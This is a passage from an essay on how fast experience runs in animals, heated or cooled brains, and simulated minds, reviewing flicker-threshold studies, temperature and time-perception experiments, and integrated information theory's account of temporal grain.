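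Most of the flicker data come from eye recordings, which show what the retina can follow but not what the animal experiences. Behavioural tests come closer, but even they don't prove that an animal consciously sees the flicker. Schukraft suggests that the tsetse fly may use its very fast vision to trigger reflexes without any conscious decision.

People's flicker thresholds fall in dim light, but time doesn't seem to speed up when somebody turns off a lamp. Schukraft accepts that the threshold at any given moment therefore can't track felt time. He suggests that the maximum threshold, measured in the best light, could still reflect a limit that the brain sets. That is possible, but the maximum also depends on the eye, so a higher maximum could simply mean a better retina.

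Even if a flycatcher consciously sees flicker at 145 hertz, it doesn't necessarily have a separate visual experience for each flash, or at least 145 per second. People can see that a 40-hertz light is flickering, but above about 10 hertz they can't reliably tell whether two flickering lights are in step. They seem to see flicker as a quality of the light, without experiencing each flash separately. Lee's view that the brain first gathers timing information and then represents it in a single experience would explain this, as would Herzog's view that conscious moments are long.

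Boström and colleagues illustrated their results with a film of two bluebottles chasing each other, shown first at normal speed and then slowed down to suggest how a flycatcher might see them. The film gives a good idea of how much detail the bird can pick out, but a poor idea of how long the chase feels to it. If a camera records the chase at 240 frames per second and a screen shows every frame at normal speed, the chase looks smoother but doesn't seem to last longer. The slowed version looks slow to us because it spreads the frames over more time while our own pace stays the same. The film therefore can't show whether the flycatcher's own pace is faster, which is what it was meant to illustrate.

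A flicker threshold may reflect the speed of one sense rather than the whole mind, and some animals have more than one threshold for vision alone. *Spectral sensitivity and temporal resolution of the sexually dimorphic compound eyes* (2025) reports thresholds of about 149 hertz in the upper part of a male mayfly's eye and about 104 in the lower part. If felt time followed the threshold, time would pass 1.4 times more slowly in the upper part of the mayfly's view than in the lower part. *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders* (2026) reports a threshold of about 25 hertz in one pair of a spider's eyes and just above 10 in another.

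Flicker tests also measure only vision, and some animals depend heavily on other senses. Bats that hunt by echo need fast hearing, and rats sense much of their surroundings with their whiskers, so a low flicker threshold is little reason to think either has slow experiences.

Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth made a broader objection in June 2026, in the paper *Timescapes of Non-Human Experience*. According to The Debrief's *Scientists Say ‘Timescapes’ Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time*, they argue that flicker thresholds measure the sensitivity of the retina, and that even in people they don't reveal how the brain organises and revises what it perceives. LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) explains that the three propose to compare "timescapes", the characteristic ways in which different species put together and update their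 perceptions. They list five timescales:

- how close together signals must be for the brain to combine them into one percept;
- how long a later event can still change the perception of an earlier one;
- how long a percept lasts after its cause has gone;
- how quickly attention moves or lapses;
- how long one interpretation of an ambiguous scene lasts before another replaces it.

In an accelerated brain, all five would shrink by the same factor k, but real species don't appear to differ so uniformly. *Time May Move Differently Through Animal Minds* summarises some of the comparisons. When a flash appears level with a moving object, both people and macaques see the flash lagging behind, but macaques see it lag by a smaller distance. Two still pictures shown in quick succession can look like one moving object, and this happens over shorter intervals in people than in mice. Starlings and ground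 squirrels, like people, can hear a sound as continuous when a noise briefly interrupts it, but only across much shorter gaps than people can. Ground squirrels also have a high flicker threshold, so their vision and hearing may both be fast. But the evidence is too thin to give any species an overall speed.

Different parts of human vision also have different timescales. In the experiments of *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* (2025), a flickering pattern shown to one eye kept people from seeing an image shown to the other. A 4-hertz flicker kept the image out of awareness longest, but a 10-hertz flicker made it hardest to locate a target. Some slow timescales may vary little between species. *A widespread animal communication tempo may resonate with the receiver's brain* (2026) found that many unrelated species signal at about 0.5 to 4 beats per second. It proposes, with support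 from models of small circuits, that neurons in the receiver's brain respond best at that tempo. If that is right, fireflies and people may have similar slow rhythms even if their eyes are very different.

Even if all of a flycatcher's experiences came in shorter moments, only some accounts of felt duration imply that it would feel time pass more slowly. Merino-Rajme's theory implies that it would, because the bird would have more frames per second. Lee denies that there is any felt duration for the extra moments to lengthen. Schukraft finds the direct evidence discouraging, since the few relevant experiments suggest that flicker thresholds don't correlate with the differences in people's estimates of duration that a change in felt time might cause.

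### The argument from evolution

Schukraft expects a link despite these gaps mainly because of natural selection. Fast vision uses energy, so animals should evolve it only if they can act on the information it provides. When acting well takes a conscious decision, more subjective time to decide would also help. A ground squirrel that spots a predator must judge whether the predator has seen it, whether it can get back to its burrow, and which alarm call to give. Squirrels that could fit more thinking into the same half-second should survive more often.

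This is a good reason to expect fast vision and fast decisions to evolve together, at least in flexible animals. But the advantage comes from making a better decision sooner, and a faster unconscious process would help just as much. Schukraft admits that evolution can explain the differences in flicker thresholds without any difference in felt time. If the argument works, reaction times and decision speed should be better evidence of felt time than flicker thresholds, because they reflect more of the nervous system.

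### Warm eyes and faster steps

If better evidence showed that a second feels longer to a flycatcher than to a person, the step-count view could explain it, because a nervous system with faster parts gets through more steps per second. Theories that tie experience to physical processes could explain it equally well, because a faster nervous system might also have faster rhythms and shorter neural timescales. The finding would be harder to reconcile with a theory that says a moment of experience lasts the same number of milliseconds in every animal.

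Comparing species is also a poor way to test the step-count formula. The speedup factor k compares two runs of the same computation, and a flycatcher's brain isn't a human brain running faster. Counting every neural event instead wouldn't help, since the human brain has far more neurons and the count would imply that humans experience much more time per second.

A better comparison would be one animal whose nervous system runs at different speeds. Swordfish come close, because a muscle behind their eyes has evolved into a heater. According to *Fisheries conservation on the high seas*, it can keep their eyes and brain 10 to 15 °C warmer than the water, which helps them track fast prey in cold water. Kerstin Fritsches and her colleagues studied how this warming affects their vision in 2005. *Temporal vision*, a 2021 review, estimates that keeping the retina above 20 °C improves its temporal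 resolution more than tenfold.

A tenfold gain is surprisingly large. According to the review, light-sensitive cells in amphibians typically respond two to three times faster for every 10 °C of warming. At that rate, warming the swordfish's eye by 10 to 15 °C would make it about 2 to 5 times faster. A tenfold gain would require both a steeper response to temperature, like the roughly fourfold change per 10 °C in mammalian cells, and a difference of more than 15 °C. That isn't impossible, since swordfish can pass through a 20 °C change in water temperature within minutes.

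Bumblebees also see faster when they are warm. In *Walking bumblebees see faster*, heat from the flight muscles warmed the eyes of walking bees and sped up their electrical response to light. The experiment measured only the eye, so it can't show whether the rest of the nervous system also sped up. If it didn't, the bee is like a simulated person who gets a faster camera but whose brain model runs at the same speed. The bee would then gain no extra felt time under the step-count formula or under a theory that ties moments of experience to rhythms in the brain.

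The swordfish is more interesting because its heater warms the brain along with the eyes. If the whole brain sped up by the same factor, the fish would be a natural version of the accelerated brain. But warming doesn't speed up the brain uniformly, because different cells and chemical reactions respond to temperature by different amounts. Warming also shortens physical processes and increases the number of steps per second at the same time, so even if a swordfish could report how long a hunt felt, the report wouldn't help distinguish between the theories. People can report how long an experience felt, and their brains also warm up and cool down, though over a much smaller range.

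## What happens to felt time when a living brain runs faster or slower?

The nearest real cases to an accelerated brain are people and animals whose brains are warmer or colder than usual. These cases are mild because chemistry keeps warm tissue from running much faster. A fever speeds up a human brain only slightly, but a person with a fever, unlike an animal such as a swordfish, can say when a minute seems to have passed.

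### How much faster can warmth make a brain?

Biologists describe the effect of warmth with a number called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. For most of the chemistry in a neuron it is between two and three. If the temperature changes by ΔT degrees, the speedup factor is

k = Q10^(ΔT/10)

With a Q10 of 2.5, one extra degree multiplies the rate by 2.5^0.1, or about 1.10. If the step-count formula applied directly, an hour with a one-degree fever would contain about 66 minutes of felt time.

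*Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* gives 36 to 39 °C as the normal range for mammalian brains. Human brains can pass 40 °C during an infection or in hot, humid weather, but rapid rises can trigger seizures. Warming from 37 to 40 °C gives a k of about 1.3. A k of 1,000 would require warming the brain by about 75 °C, to above the boiling point of water. Neurons would stop firing long before that. *Thermal block of action potentials is primarily due to voltage-dependent potassium currents* reproduces this effect in a model.

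Warmth also doesn't speed up every process equally. The Q10 values below come from Banerjee, Egger and Long (2021), *Using focal cooling to link neural dynamics and behavior*, except the value for ion channels (the pores through which charged atoms enter and leave a neuron), which comes from *Temperature manipulation of neuronal dynamics in a forebrain motor control nucleus*.

| Process | Q10 | Speedup from 3 °C of warming |
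|---|---|---|
| Travel of an impulse along a nerve fibre | 1.3 | 8% |
| Duration of an impulse | 2 | 23% |
| Opening and closing of ion channels | 3 | 39% |
| A slow rhythm in a guinea pig's brainstem | 4 | 52% |

Warming can even slow some neural circuits. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes circuits whose neurons inhibit each other. If warming strengthens certain currents without making them switch on sooner, some of these circuits cycle more slowly and others keep the same pace.

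Uneven warming could therefore upset the relative timing of a brain's processes, though some circuits preserve their relative timing. About 30 neurons in a crab produce a rhythm that drives its stomach muscles, and they keep producing it after researchers remove them from the animal. Banerjee and colleagues compared recordings at 23 °C and 15 °C. The rhythm was slower at 15 °C, but three types of neuron still fired in the same order and for nearly the same share of each cycle. The rhythm has a Q10 of 2.3, although the currents behind it have values from 1.6 to 3. They suggest that this robustness may have evolved to help animals cope with changes in surrounding temperature. A human brain normally stays within a few degrees, so it may not have needed this robustness.

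### Counting seconds in the heat

In 1933 the physiologist Hudson Hoagland proposed that people judge time with a chemical clock that runs faster when they are warm. Hoagland and Perkins (1935) then measured how steeply time judgements and heart rate change with temperature, in the units chemists use for reactions. They found 24,000 calories for time judgements and 29,400 for the heart, or roughly 13% and 17% per degree near normal body temperature. They concluded that a chemical "master reaction" controls the estimation of short intervals.

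Studies of this kind usually ask people to signal when a set time has passed. Someone whose internal clock runs at k times its normal speed signals too early, after 1/k of that time. With a 10% speedup, they would signal that a minute had passed after about 55 seconds. Hines, Poulter and colleagues (2023) review three of these experiments in *Frequency matters*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

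| Experiment | Change in temperature | Change in the interval people produced | Change in clock speed | Expected if Q10 is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock, heated helmet | 0.8 °C warmer | 1 second: from 1.06 to 0.98 s | 8% faster | 8% faster |
| Hancock, heated helmet | 0.8 °C warmer | 41 seconds: from 46.0 to 40.0 s | 15% faster | 8% faster |
| Baddeley, divers in cold water | 1.3 °C cooler | 1 minute: from about 64 to 70 s | 9% slower | 11% slower |
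| Aschoff, people living underground | A few tenths of a degree warmer | 10 seconds: about 1 s shorter | 11% faster | 3 or 4% faster |

The changes go in the direction that a chemical clock predicts, but Aschoff's is about three times larger than predicted, and Hancock's helmet had twice as much effect on long intervals as on short ones, so something besides the speed of chemical reactions must be involved. In Hancock's earlier helmet experiments, reported in *An Endogenous Metric for the Perception of Short Temporal Intervals*, only severe heating clearly shortened people's estimates. The results for cooling were ambiguous, and he rejected the idea that felt time simply follows body temperature.

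Wearden and Penton-Voak (1995), in *Feeling the heat*, reviewed experiments published between 1927 and 1993. In almost all of them, subjective time ran faster when people were warmer than normal, and it ran slower in the few that cooled people. Most participants judged intervals shorter than 100 seconds, probably by counting. This is a serious weakness, because a person can count faster without each second feeling any longer. Wearden and Penton-Voak thought arousal was the most promising explanation, since people who are uncomfortably hot are also more alert and agitated.

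Arousal alone could change felt time about as much as a small rise in body temperature does. In the 1990s, Penton-Voak, Edwards and colleagues played people trains of clicks and changed how long short events seemed by about 10%, roughly the effect expected from one degree of warming. But heart rate, a common sign of arousal, doesn't explain the temperature results well. Of Baddeley's 20 divers, 16 counted faster when their temperature was higher, but only 12 counted faster when their heart rate was higher.

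van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019), in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, tried to avoid some of the earlier problems, such as tests at different times of day. They trained 27 men to press a button twice, one second apart, and tested them in a bath at 36 °C on one day and at 38 °C on another. The men stayed in for an hour or until their core temperature reached 38.5 °C. By the end of the hot bath, their one-second intervals had become shorter.

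The men also had one second to choose which of two shapes was flickering more often. In the hot bath they answered sooner and made slightly more mistakes. Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which a person collects evidence for each option until one of them reaches a threshold. Heat lowered the threshold, so the men settled for less evidence, but it did not reliably change how quickly they collected it. If heat sped up the whole brain, they should have collected evidence faster. The men found the hot bath difficult, and van Maanen and colleagues suspect that their attention slipped, which could have hidden an increase in speed. If their attention did not slip, heat speeds up whatever people use to time a second more than it speeds up the rest of their thinking.

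### Cooling one part of the brain

Heating a person's whole body makes it hard to separate the effects of a faster brain from those of discomfort. Researchers can avoid this by changing the temperature of a single brain region. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, studied zebra finches, which repeat the same song, half a second to a second long. They used a small electric device to cool HVC, a cluster of forebrain neurons that helps control singing. Cooling made the ten birds' songs 17 to 45% longer, but the songs sounded almost the same.

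The song stretched by about 3% per degree at every level, from details within a syllable to the intervals between whole repetitions, though the silent gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables. Long and Fee then cooled RA, the next region along the pathway. Cooling it by 10 °C made its neurons fire 2.5 times more slowly while the bird was at rest, but the song kept its normal timing. Long and Fee think that neurons in HVC set one another off in sequence, and that cooling makes each one slower to trigger the next. RA follows this sequence without setting the pace, so its own speed hardly affects the song's timing.

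A change of 3% per degree corresponds to a Q10 of about 1.3, far below the rule of thumb's 2.5. The speed of impulses along nerve fibres has the same Q10, and Banerjee and colleagues cite later evidence that travel times within HVC largely set the pace of the song. If so, a brain's overall speedup depends on which process limits its speed, and the 10% figure is only a rough guide.

The pattern doesn't always hold. When Long's laboratory cooled part of the motor cortex in singing mice, they sang longer songs by adding notes, and the notes themselves did not get longer. The cortex seems to set how long a song lasts, while a circuit elsewhere produces the notes at its own rate.

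In *Functional Segregation of Cortical Regions Underlying Speech Timing and Articulation*, Long, Katlowitz and colleagues (2016) cooled patches of cortex by an estimated 6 or 7 °C in 16 patients who were awake during surgery for epilepsy or a brain tumour. The patients counted or recited the days of the week during the cooling. Cooling Broca's region, in the left hemisphere, mostly changed the timing of speech, while cooling the speech area of the motor cortex mostly made it less clear. Cooling stretched some part of the speech at 10 of the 39 sites. At 6 others it made speech faster, which a simple Q10 rule can't explain. The experiments didn't measure felt time, so a patient who spoke more slowly may have felt time passing as usual.

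Rats provide more direct evidence about judgements of time. In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023), Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues warmed and cooled the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, in rats that had learned to judge whether an interval was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview). Warming the striatum compressed its activity in time and cooling stretched it. According to a talk abstract from the ENS in Paris, rats overestimated durations when the striatum was warm and underestimated them when it was cold, but the timing of their movements stayed the same.

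General arousal can't easily explain this result, because only the striatum changed temperature. The result also shows that judgements of time can shift while most of the brain runs at its normal speed. This may also be what happens when a person with a fever counts too fast.

### Falling 31 metres

The free-fall experiment by Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman changed people's sense of duration without deliberately changing the speed of their brains. Each volunteer wore a wrist display that switched rapidly between a number and its negative image. The number is easy to read at a slow rate, but at a high enough rate the two images merge into a uniform glow. In daytime tests, volunteers could no longer read the number when each cycle lasted about 47 milliseconds on average. The experimenters then made each cycle 6 milliseconds shorter than the volunteer's limit. Estimated duration increased by 36%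 in the experiment. If vision had sped up by the same amount, the limit would have fallen to about 35 milliseconds and the digits would have become readable. Stetson and colleagues calculated that volunteers would then have got 79% of them right, but they did no better than volunteers who stayed on the ground.

The evidence for longer duration is much thinner, because only seven people gave estimates. Each watched someone else fall, then imagined that fall and timed it with a stopwatch. After falling themselves, they timed their own fall the same way. The estimates averaged 2.17 seconds for the other person's fall and 2.96 seconds for their own, while the real fall took 2.49 seconds. Part of the 36% difference between the estimates therefore comes from underestimating the other person's fall. People overestimated their own fall by only 19%.

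Stetson and colleagues think a frightening fall seems longer in retrospect because fear leads the brain to store richer memories of it. If Phillips is right that people measure events against their own stream of thought, racing thoughts could have made the fall seem long while it was happening. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people signal during a longer fall when they think a second has passed. Racing thoughts should make them signal early, but richer memories should not, since they make the fall seem longer only in retrospect.

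Later studies of fear and time have had mixed results, but the ones described here did not repeat the digit test. *The mind's clock in sport* (2026) describes a study by Campbell and Bryant in which novice skydivers who reported more fear remembered the jump as longer, while those who reported more excitement remembered it as shorter. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (2020) reports that time seemed to pass faster with anxiety and that fear made no difference.

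A fall is a poor test of a faster brain, because the brain would have to warm by more than 3 °C in two and a half seconds to run 36% faster through warmth alone.

### Why these experiments don't settle the question

None of these experiments counts moments of experience, and only the free-fall study tests resolution.

| Experiment | What changed speed | What the researchers measured | Which quantity it bears on |
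|---|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | The whole brain, unevenly | Intervals that people produced | Felt duration, indirectly |
| Rat striatum | One region | Judgements of "longer" or "shorter" | Judged duration |
| Birdsong and speech | One region | The timing and quality of sounds | None of the three |
| Free fall | Probably nothing | Reading digits; estimates afterwards | Resolution; remembered duration |

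Even if a better study showed that an hour with a fever feels longer, that wouldn't favour the step-count view over theories that tie experience to brain rhythms, because the rhythms speed up too, as with the swordfish. Hines and colleagues report that in rats, the frequency of the theta rhythm, a slow oscillation in the hippocampus, follows body temperature almost perfectly between 24 and 42 °C.

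A theory on which each moment lasts a fixed number of milliseconds predicts something different. But the difference would be hard to detect, because a one-degree fever should lengthen felt time by only about 10%, and a train of clicks can change judgements of duration by that much.

A digital simulation would separate the steps from the biology, since engineers could run the same program at any speed. But the simulated person's reports are also part of the program. If their virtual world ran at the same pace, they would give the same answer at every speed about how long an hour had felt, even if the experience had changed.

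## What sets the pace of experience in integrated information theory?

In integrated information theory, whether a simulated person is conscious depends on the physical system running the simulation, not on what that person reports. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has developed the theory with many colleagues since 2004. It implies that an ordinary computer has nothing like human experience, whatever program it runs. It also includes a procedure for finding how long a moment of experience lasts.

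### Experience as causal structure

Tononi starts from experience and works back to what a physical system must be like to have it. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for the one who has it, it is this experience and no other, it is a single whole, it has definite borders, and it has a structure. A woman who wakes up in her bedroom sees the wall, the bed and her own body together. She doesn't see the left half of the room separately from the right half, and her experience doesn't include the wall behind her head. Albantakis and colleagues leave time off the list because they think that timeless experiences are conceivable and that some people reach them in meditation.

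Each property has a physical counterpart. In this theory, a thing exists physically if it has cause-effect power, meaning that it can change other things and they can change it. For a system of simple on/off units, researchers can in principle put the system into each possible state and record how likely each next state is. The resulting table contains all the information needed to apply the theory. Two systems with the same table have the same cause-effect power, even if they are made of different materials.

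To find out whether a system is a single whole, researchers divide its units into parts, remove the parts' influence on one another, and calculate how much less the system's present state then determines about its own past and future. They do this for every possible division and keep the one that causes the smallest reduction. That reduction is the system's integrated information, written φ (phi). Two unconnected clocks have a φ of zero as a system, because separating them changes nothing. φ is also zero if one part affects the rest but the rest doesn't affect it. In a model of cell division in yeast, described in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016), one element triggers the cycle without receiving any feedback, so no system that includes it has integrated information.

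Older papers, including that one, write the quantity as a capital Φ. In the current version of the theory, φ measures how irreducible a system is. Φ is the sum of the φ values of everything in the system's causal structure, and it measures how much experience the system has.

Many overlapping groups of neurons in one brain could have some integrated information (φ). Under the exclusion rule, only the group with the highest φ has an experience, and the groups that overlap with it have none. The rule fits the observation that experience has definite borders, but doesn't follow from that observation, since someone could agree that a person has one definite experience at a time and still doubt that the highest φ determines which group has it. Most of what the theory implies about speed depends on this rule.

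Within the winning group, many combinations of units have causes and effects of their own, and these overlap. Tononi identifies the experience with this whole pattern, which he calls the cause-effect structure.

### Finding the temporal grain

The exclusion rule also covers time. Tononi wrote in 2015 that each experience "flows at the speed it flows, neither faster nor slower", a line that Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan (2022) quote and criticise in *In search of lost time*. The claim is about definiteness, not a fixed speed. One can describe a brain by what its units do in each minute, second, millisecond or microsecond, but only one of these descriptions counts for the experience. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, it is the one at the grain with the highest φ.

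Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, set out the current procedure. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Pick a candidate interval, and a way of sorting whatever a unit does during that interval into "on" or "off".
2. Put the units through every history that counts as a given state, all equally often, and work out how likely each next state is.
3. Find the cut that does the least damage. This gives φ for that interval.
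4. Repeat for every other interval and every way of grouping small units into larger ones, and keep the highest φ.

A larger unit must be irreducible, and more so than anything one could build from its parts. Without this condition, researchers could count pieces that barely interact as a whole.

In integrated information theory, a coarser description of a system can have more causal power than a finer one. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* gives a simple example. Three gates, A, B and C, send signals to each other through six relays, which repeat whatever they receive one step later. Each gate turns on when exactly one of the other two was on two steps earlier. All the gates and relays are currently off.

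With an interval of one step, the system has nine units. If gate A is off, its two incoming relays must have been both off or both on, and its two outgoing relays will be off next. Each gate therefore has causes and effects. The relays add no further structure. If a relay is off, the gate that feeds it must have been off, but the next state of the gate it feeds also depends on another relay. The two relays that feed a gate jointly determine its next state, but together they give no more information about the past than they do separately. The structure therefore has three separate pieces, one for each gate. A cut can damage one and leave the other two intact, so Φ is only 0.25.

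With an interval of two steps, the system has three units, each made up of a gate and its relays. Suppose A and B are both off. Since A is off, B and C must have matched, and since B is off, A and C must have matched, so the three gates were either all on or all off. Together, the states of A and B also determine that C will be off next. None of this follows from the state of either gate alone. The same is true of the other two pairs, and each pair's constraints involve all three gates, so any cut disrupts all of these constraints. Φ rises to 1.875. If a step took 5 milliseconds, the two-step description would give a grain of 10 milliseconds, provided no other description had a higher Φ.

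A longer interval doesn't always win. The same paper describes 55 identical gates in five groups of 11.

| Description | Interval | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 55 single gates | 1 step | 0.453 |
| 20 larger units | 2 steps | 0.080 |
| 5 larger units | 4 steps | 2.333 |

The exclusion postulate keeps the four-step description and discards the others. Many other groupings scored zero, some because their units did not all affect one another over any single interval. These figures come from an older formula, but the current one gives similar results. In a system of eight units, Marshall and colleagues found that φ was at most 0.135 for single units, and 1.118 for two larger units over two steps.

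In *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) tried the search on noisier systems. They simulated two units that influence each other after a delay of 10 time steps, and Φ was highest at an interval of 10 steps. They then analysed electrical recordings from the brains of 13 fruit flies, awake and under anaesthesia. Φ did not peak at any intermediate interval, but fell as the interval grew under one definition of intervals and rose under another. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised Φ did peak at about 5 milliseconds, but only under one definition. The search can therefore find an interval that researchers have built in, but there is little evidence so far that it finds one in a real brain.

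Nobody has calculated the human grain either. Marshall and colleagues suggest about 30 milliseconds, assuming that the units are minicolumns, small columns of neurons in the cortex. Northoff and Zilio (2022) put the theory's prediction at 100 to 300 milliseconds. Such figures are based on psychological experiments, including tests of when two stimuli seem simultaneous, so they can't also count as successful predictions of those experiments. A more distinctive prediction is that changes faster than the grain don't affect experience. If neurons changed the timing of their impulses without switching any unit on or off, the rest of the brain might respond differently, but the experience would stay the same.

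### How a moment can contain a melody

Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) argue in *Why does time feel the way it does?* that an experience can present a longer stretch of time than it occupies, because felt time is "a structure, not a process". On their account, we could hear a tune even if experience has a grain of 30 milliseconds, which seems far too short for one.

Comolatti and colleagues model a row of seven units, a to g. Sound enters at g and a separate delay line moves its trace towards a, so the row keeps about 210 milliseconds of the recent past. If d and g are on, there was a note just now and another about 90 milliseconds earlier. This record doesn't feel like anything in itself. Comolatti and colleagues focus on the fact that each unit affects its neighbour on one side much more strongly than its neighbour on the other. The group c, d, e, f, for example, has its cause in d,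 e and f and its effect in c, d and e. Causes are shifted towards the present end of the row and effects towards the past end.

The theory matches these lopsided groups with felt moments, which seem to slip away from now. Some groups contain others, and neighbouring groups overlap and combine into longer ones, just as short moments do within the present. A moment's felt duration is the number of instants, the smallest moments, that it includes. The theory thus includes what Husserl called retention, the awareness of notes just past, but places it entirely in the system's current state.

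A row with more units should support a longer felt present. Comolatti and colleagues also predict that stimulating the past end of the row would make a sound seem to have happened a little earlier. The idea is hard to test because nobody knows which parts of the brain, if any, have this wiring, but Comolatti and colleagues suggest looking in the auditory cortex. The model explains why time feels as if it flows, but not how fast it seems to flow. They suggest, though, that changes in the strength of connections might explain why time seems to slow down or speed up under strong emotion or drugs.

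### Is a series of moments enough?

Singhal and colleagues had objected two years earlier that the theory neglects time. They focused on a 2015 passage in which Tononi and Christof Koch describe the stream of consciousness as a series of separate snapshots that only seems continuous. But if an experience is identical to a causal structure, and experience is continuous, the structure should be continuous too. Calling the continuity an illusion doesn't help, because the illusion is part of the experience that the theory has to explain.

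Singhal and colleagues also doubt that one grain is enough. When beats alternate with bursts of noise, people hear each beat follow the last, although the snapshots would come in the order beat, noise, beat. When a melody repeats the same five notes in three successive bars, the notes sound different in the third bar because of the two before it. Listeners follow the notes and the bars at the same time, on different timescales. Singhal and colleagues propose a new axiom that every experience is extended, continuous and directed. Some meditators report timeless experiences, which could be an objection to this axiom. Singhal and colleagues answer that people also describe such states as having no content or structure, which would count against the existing axioms as well.

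The row of units partly answers this objection, since a single state can now contain a succession of notes. Bars lasting a second or more would need much longer rows, which Comolatti and colleagues expect to find at higher levels of the brain. They also no longer treat the snapshots as separate. A unit's state depends on the last 30 milliseconds or so, but that window slides forward with every tiny physical change, so each experience is almost the same as the one before. However, nothing in the model makes one experience feel continuous with the next.

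The dispute matters for faster minds. Singhal and colleagues think the theory would fit best with an extensional view, on which the experience of a succession is itself spread out in time. Comolatti and colleagues say this view implies that a present that feels half a second long takes half a second by the clock. Taken strictly, that would rule out normal experience in a brain sped up 1,000 times, where such a present would take half a millisecond. If experience only has to match the brain process in order and proportions, speed causes no difficulty. Neither group discusses accelerated brains, so these implications for them are inferences.

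### Copying the function without the structure

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to two small systems that do the same thing. One is a set of four on/off units that affect one another directly. The other is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out in order, as nearly all ordinary computers do. The computer simulates the four units perfectly, but its cause-effect structure is different, so according to the theory it doesn't have the same experience. This conclusion holds whatever system the computer simulates. Findlay and colleagues infer that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly by simulating every neuron, without reproducing human experience.

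According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer as a whole is probably not one causal entity, whatever software it runs, and breaks down into many small parts with hardly any structure of their own.

A defender of simulated minds might reply that the analysis uses the wrong interval. Suppose the computer needs 1,000 clock ticks to update all four simulated units. If we treat those 1,000 ticks as one step, the computer goes through the same states as the original system. The theory's search for the grain is supposed to find coarse descriptions like this one.

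The rules in *Intrinsic units* seem to block this reply. Two larger units can't share any of their small parts or rely on the same outside parts to carry their influence, because that would count the same causal power twice. Each unit in the original system has its own parts, but the computer uses the same processor circuits to calculate the next state of every simulated unit, so those circuits can belong to at most one of them. Without the shared routes, the simulated units have little or no influence on one another. This explanation is an inference from the rules, and it makes the verdict on computers depend heavily on the ban on double counting. Someone who thinks that shared machinery can carry several causal relationships at different times has no reason to accept the verdict.

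Raising the clock speed doesn't change this result. Each tick takes less time, but the table of probabilities for each next state stays the same, and so does the damage from every cut. The computer divides into the same small parts whether it runs at 1,000 times the brain's speed or a thousandth of it. If any of those parts had a trace of experience, a faster clock would shorten the time grain of that experience, but the experience would have nothing to do with the simulated person.

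### The four test cases

The accelerated brain comes out differently. Let φ(τ) be a brain's integrated information at an interval τ. If every process runs k times faster, whatever used to happen in a time kτ now happens in τ, so

φ_fast(τ) = φ(kτ).

If an ordinary brain's φ is highest at an interval τ*, the φ of the same brain sped up k times is highest at τ*/k, and the maximum has the same value. With a grain of 30 milliseconds and k = 1,000, the new grain is 30 microseconds. The cause-effect structure is the same at that grain, so the theory implies the same experiences. Comolatti's row would still have seven units, so the present would feel as long as before, although it would cover 210 microseconds of clock time.

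This argument holds only if every part speeds up by the same factor. If some parts sped up more than others, as happens in a fever, the table of probabilities would change at every interval. The experience could then change too, and φ might fall.

The theory therefore agrees with the step-count view that a brain sped up k times would go through its experiences k times faster. But a clock hour wouldn't necessarily feel k times longer, because Comolatti and colleagues define felt duration for moments within one present, and a series of presents is not itself a cause-effect structure. This is close to Lee's view that a stream of consciousness has no felt length as a whole. Tononi also allows that a system can have an experience while its state isn't changing. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, put the general idea as "being is not happening". If a brain stayed in one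 state for an hour, its experience would present the same fifth of a second throughout, and nothing in it would distinguish the last minute from the first.

Neither the fast nor the slow simulation has human-like experience on an ordinary computer, so the question of how long that experience feels doesn't arise. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as people are. A neuromorphic copy could therefore have normal experience at a shorter time grain, but only if each artificial neuron had its own physical parts. A chip that used one circuit for many neurons in turn would, like the ordinary computer, have no human-like experience.

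### Can anyone test this, or calculate it?

The best-known objection to the theory is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. Engineers could in principle replace a network whose units send signals back and forth for 100 steps with a network of 100 layers, each doing the work of one step. Over those 100 steps, both networks would give the same output for every input. But signals in the layered network only travel forwards, so its φ is zero, and the theory implies that it can't be conscious even if the original network is. If the evidence about experience comes from what subjects say and do, no experiment on the two networks could show that the theory is right about them.

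Defenders answer that the theory takes its requirements from experience itself and concerns what a system is rather than what it does. Tononi and Boly add that researchers should test it on people, who know that they are conscious, and then extend it to other systems by inference. For example, it should explain why consciousness disappears in dreamless sleep although the brain remains active. This method is reasonable, but evidence from people can't directly show whether causal structure or behavior matters, because human brains never differ in causal structure while agreeing in everything they do. Reports can't directly settle the question of speed either. A fast simulation and an accelerated brain in similar worlds would give the same reports about time, but the theory implies that only the brain's reports describe an experience.

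Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) challenges the theory's conclusion about computers with versions of a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial devices that respond to every signal just as the neurons did, and she behaves normally throughout. If the resulting brain can't be conscious because it is digital, her experience must have faded or vanished at some point while she kept insisting that nothing had changed.

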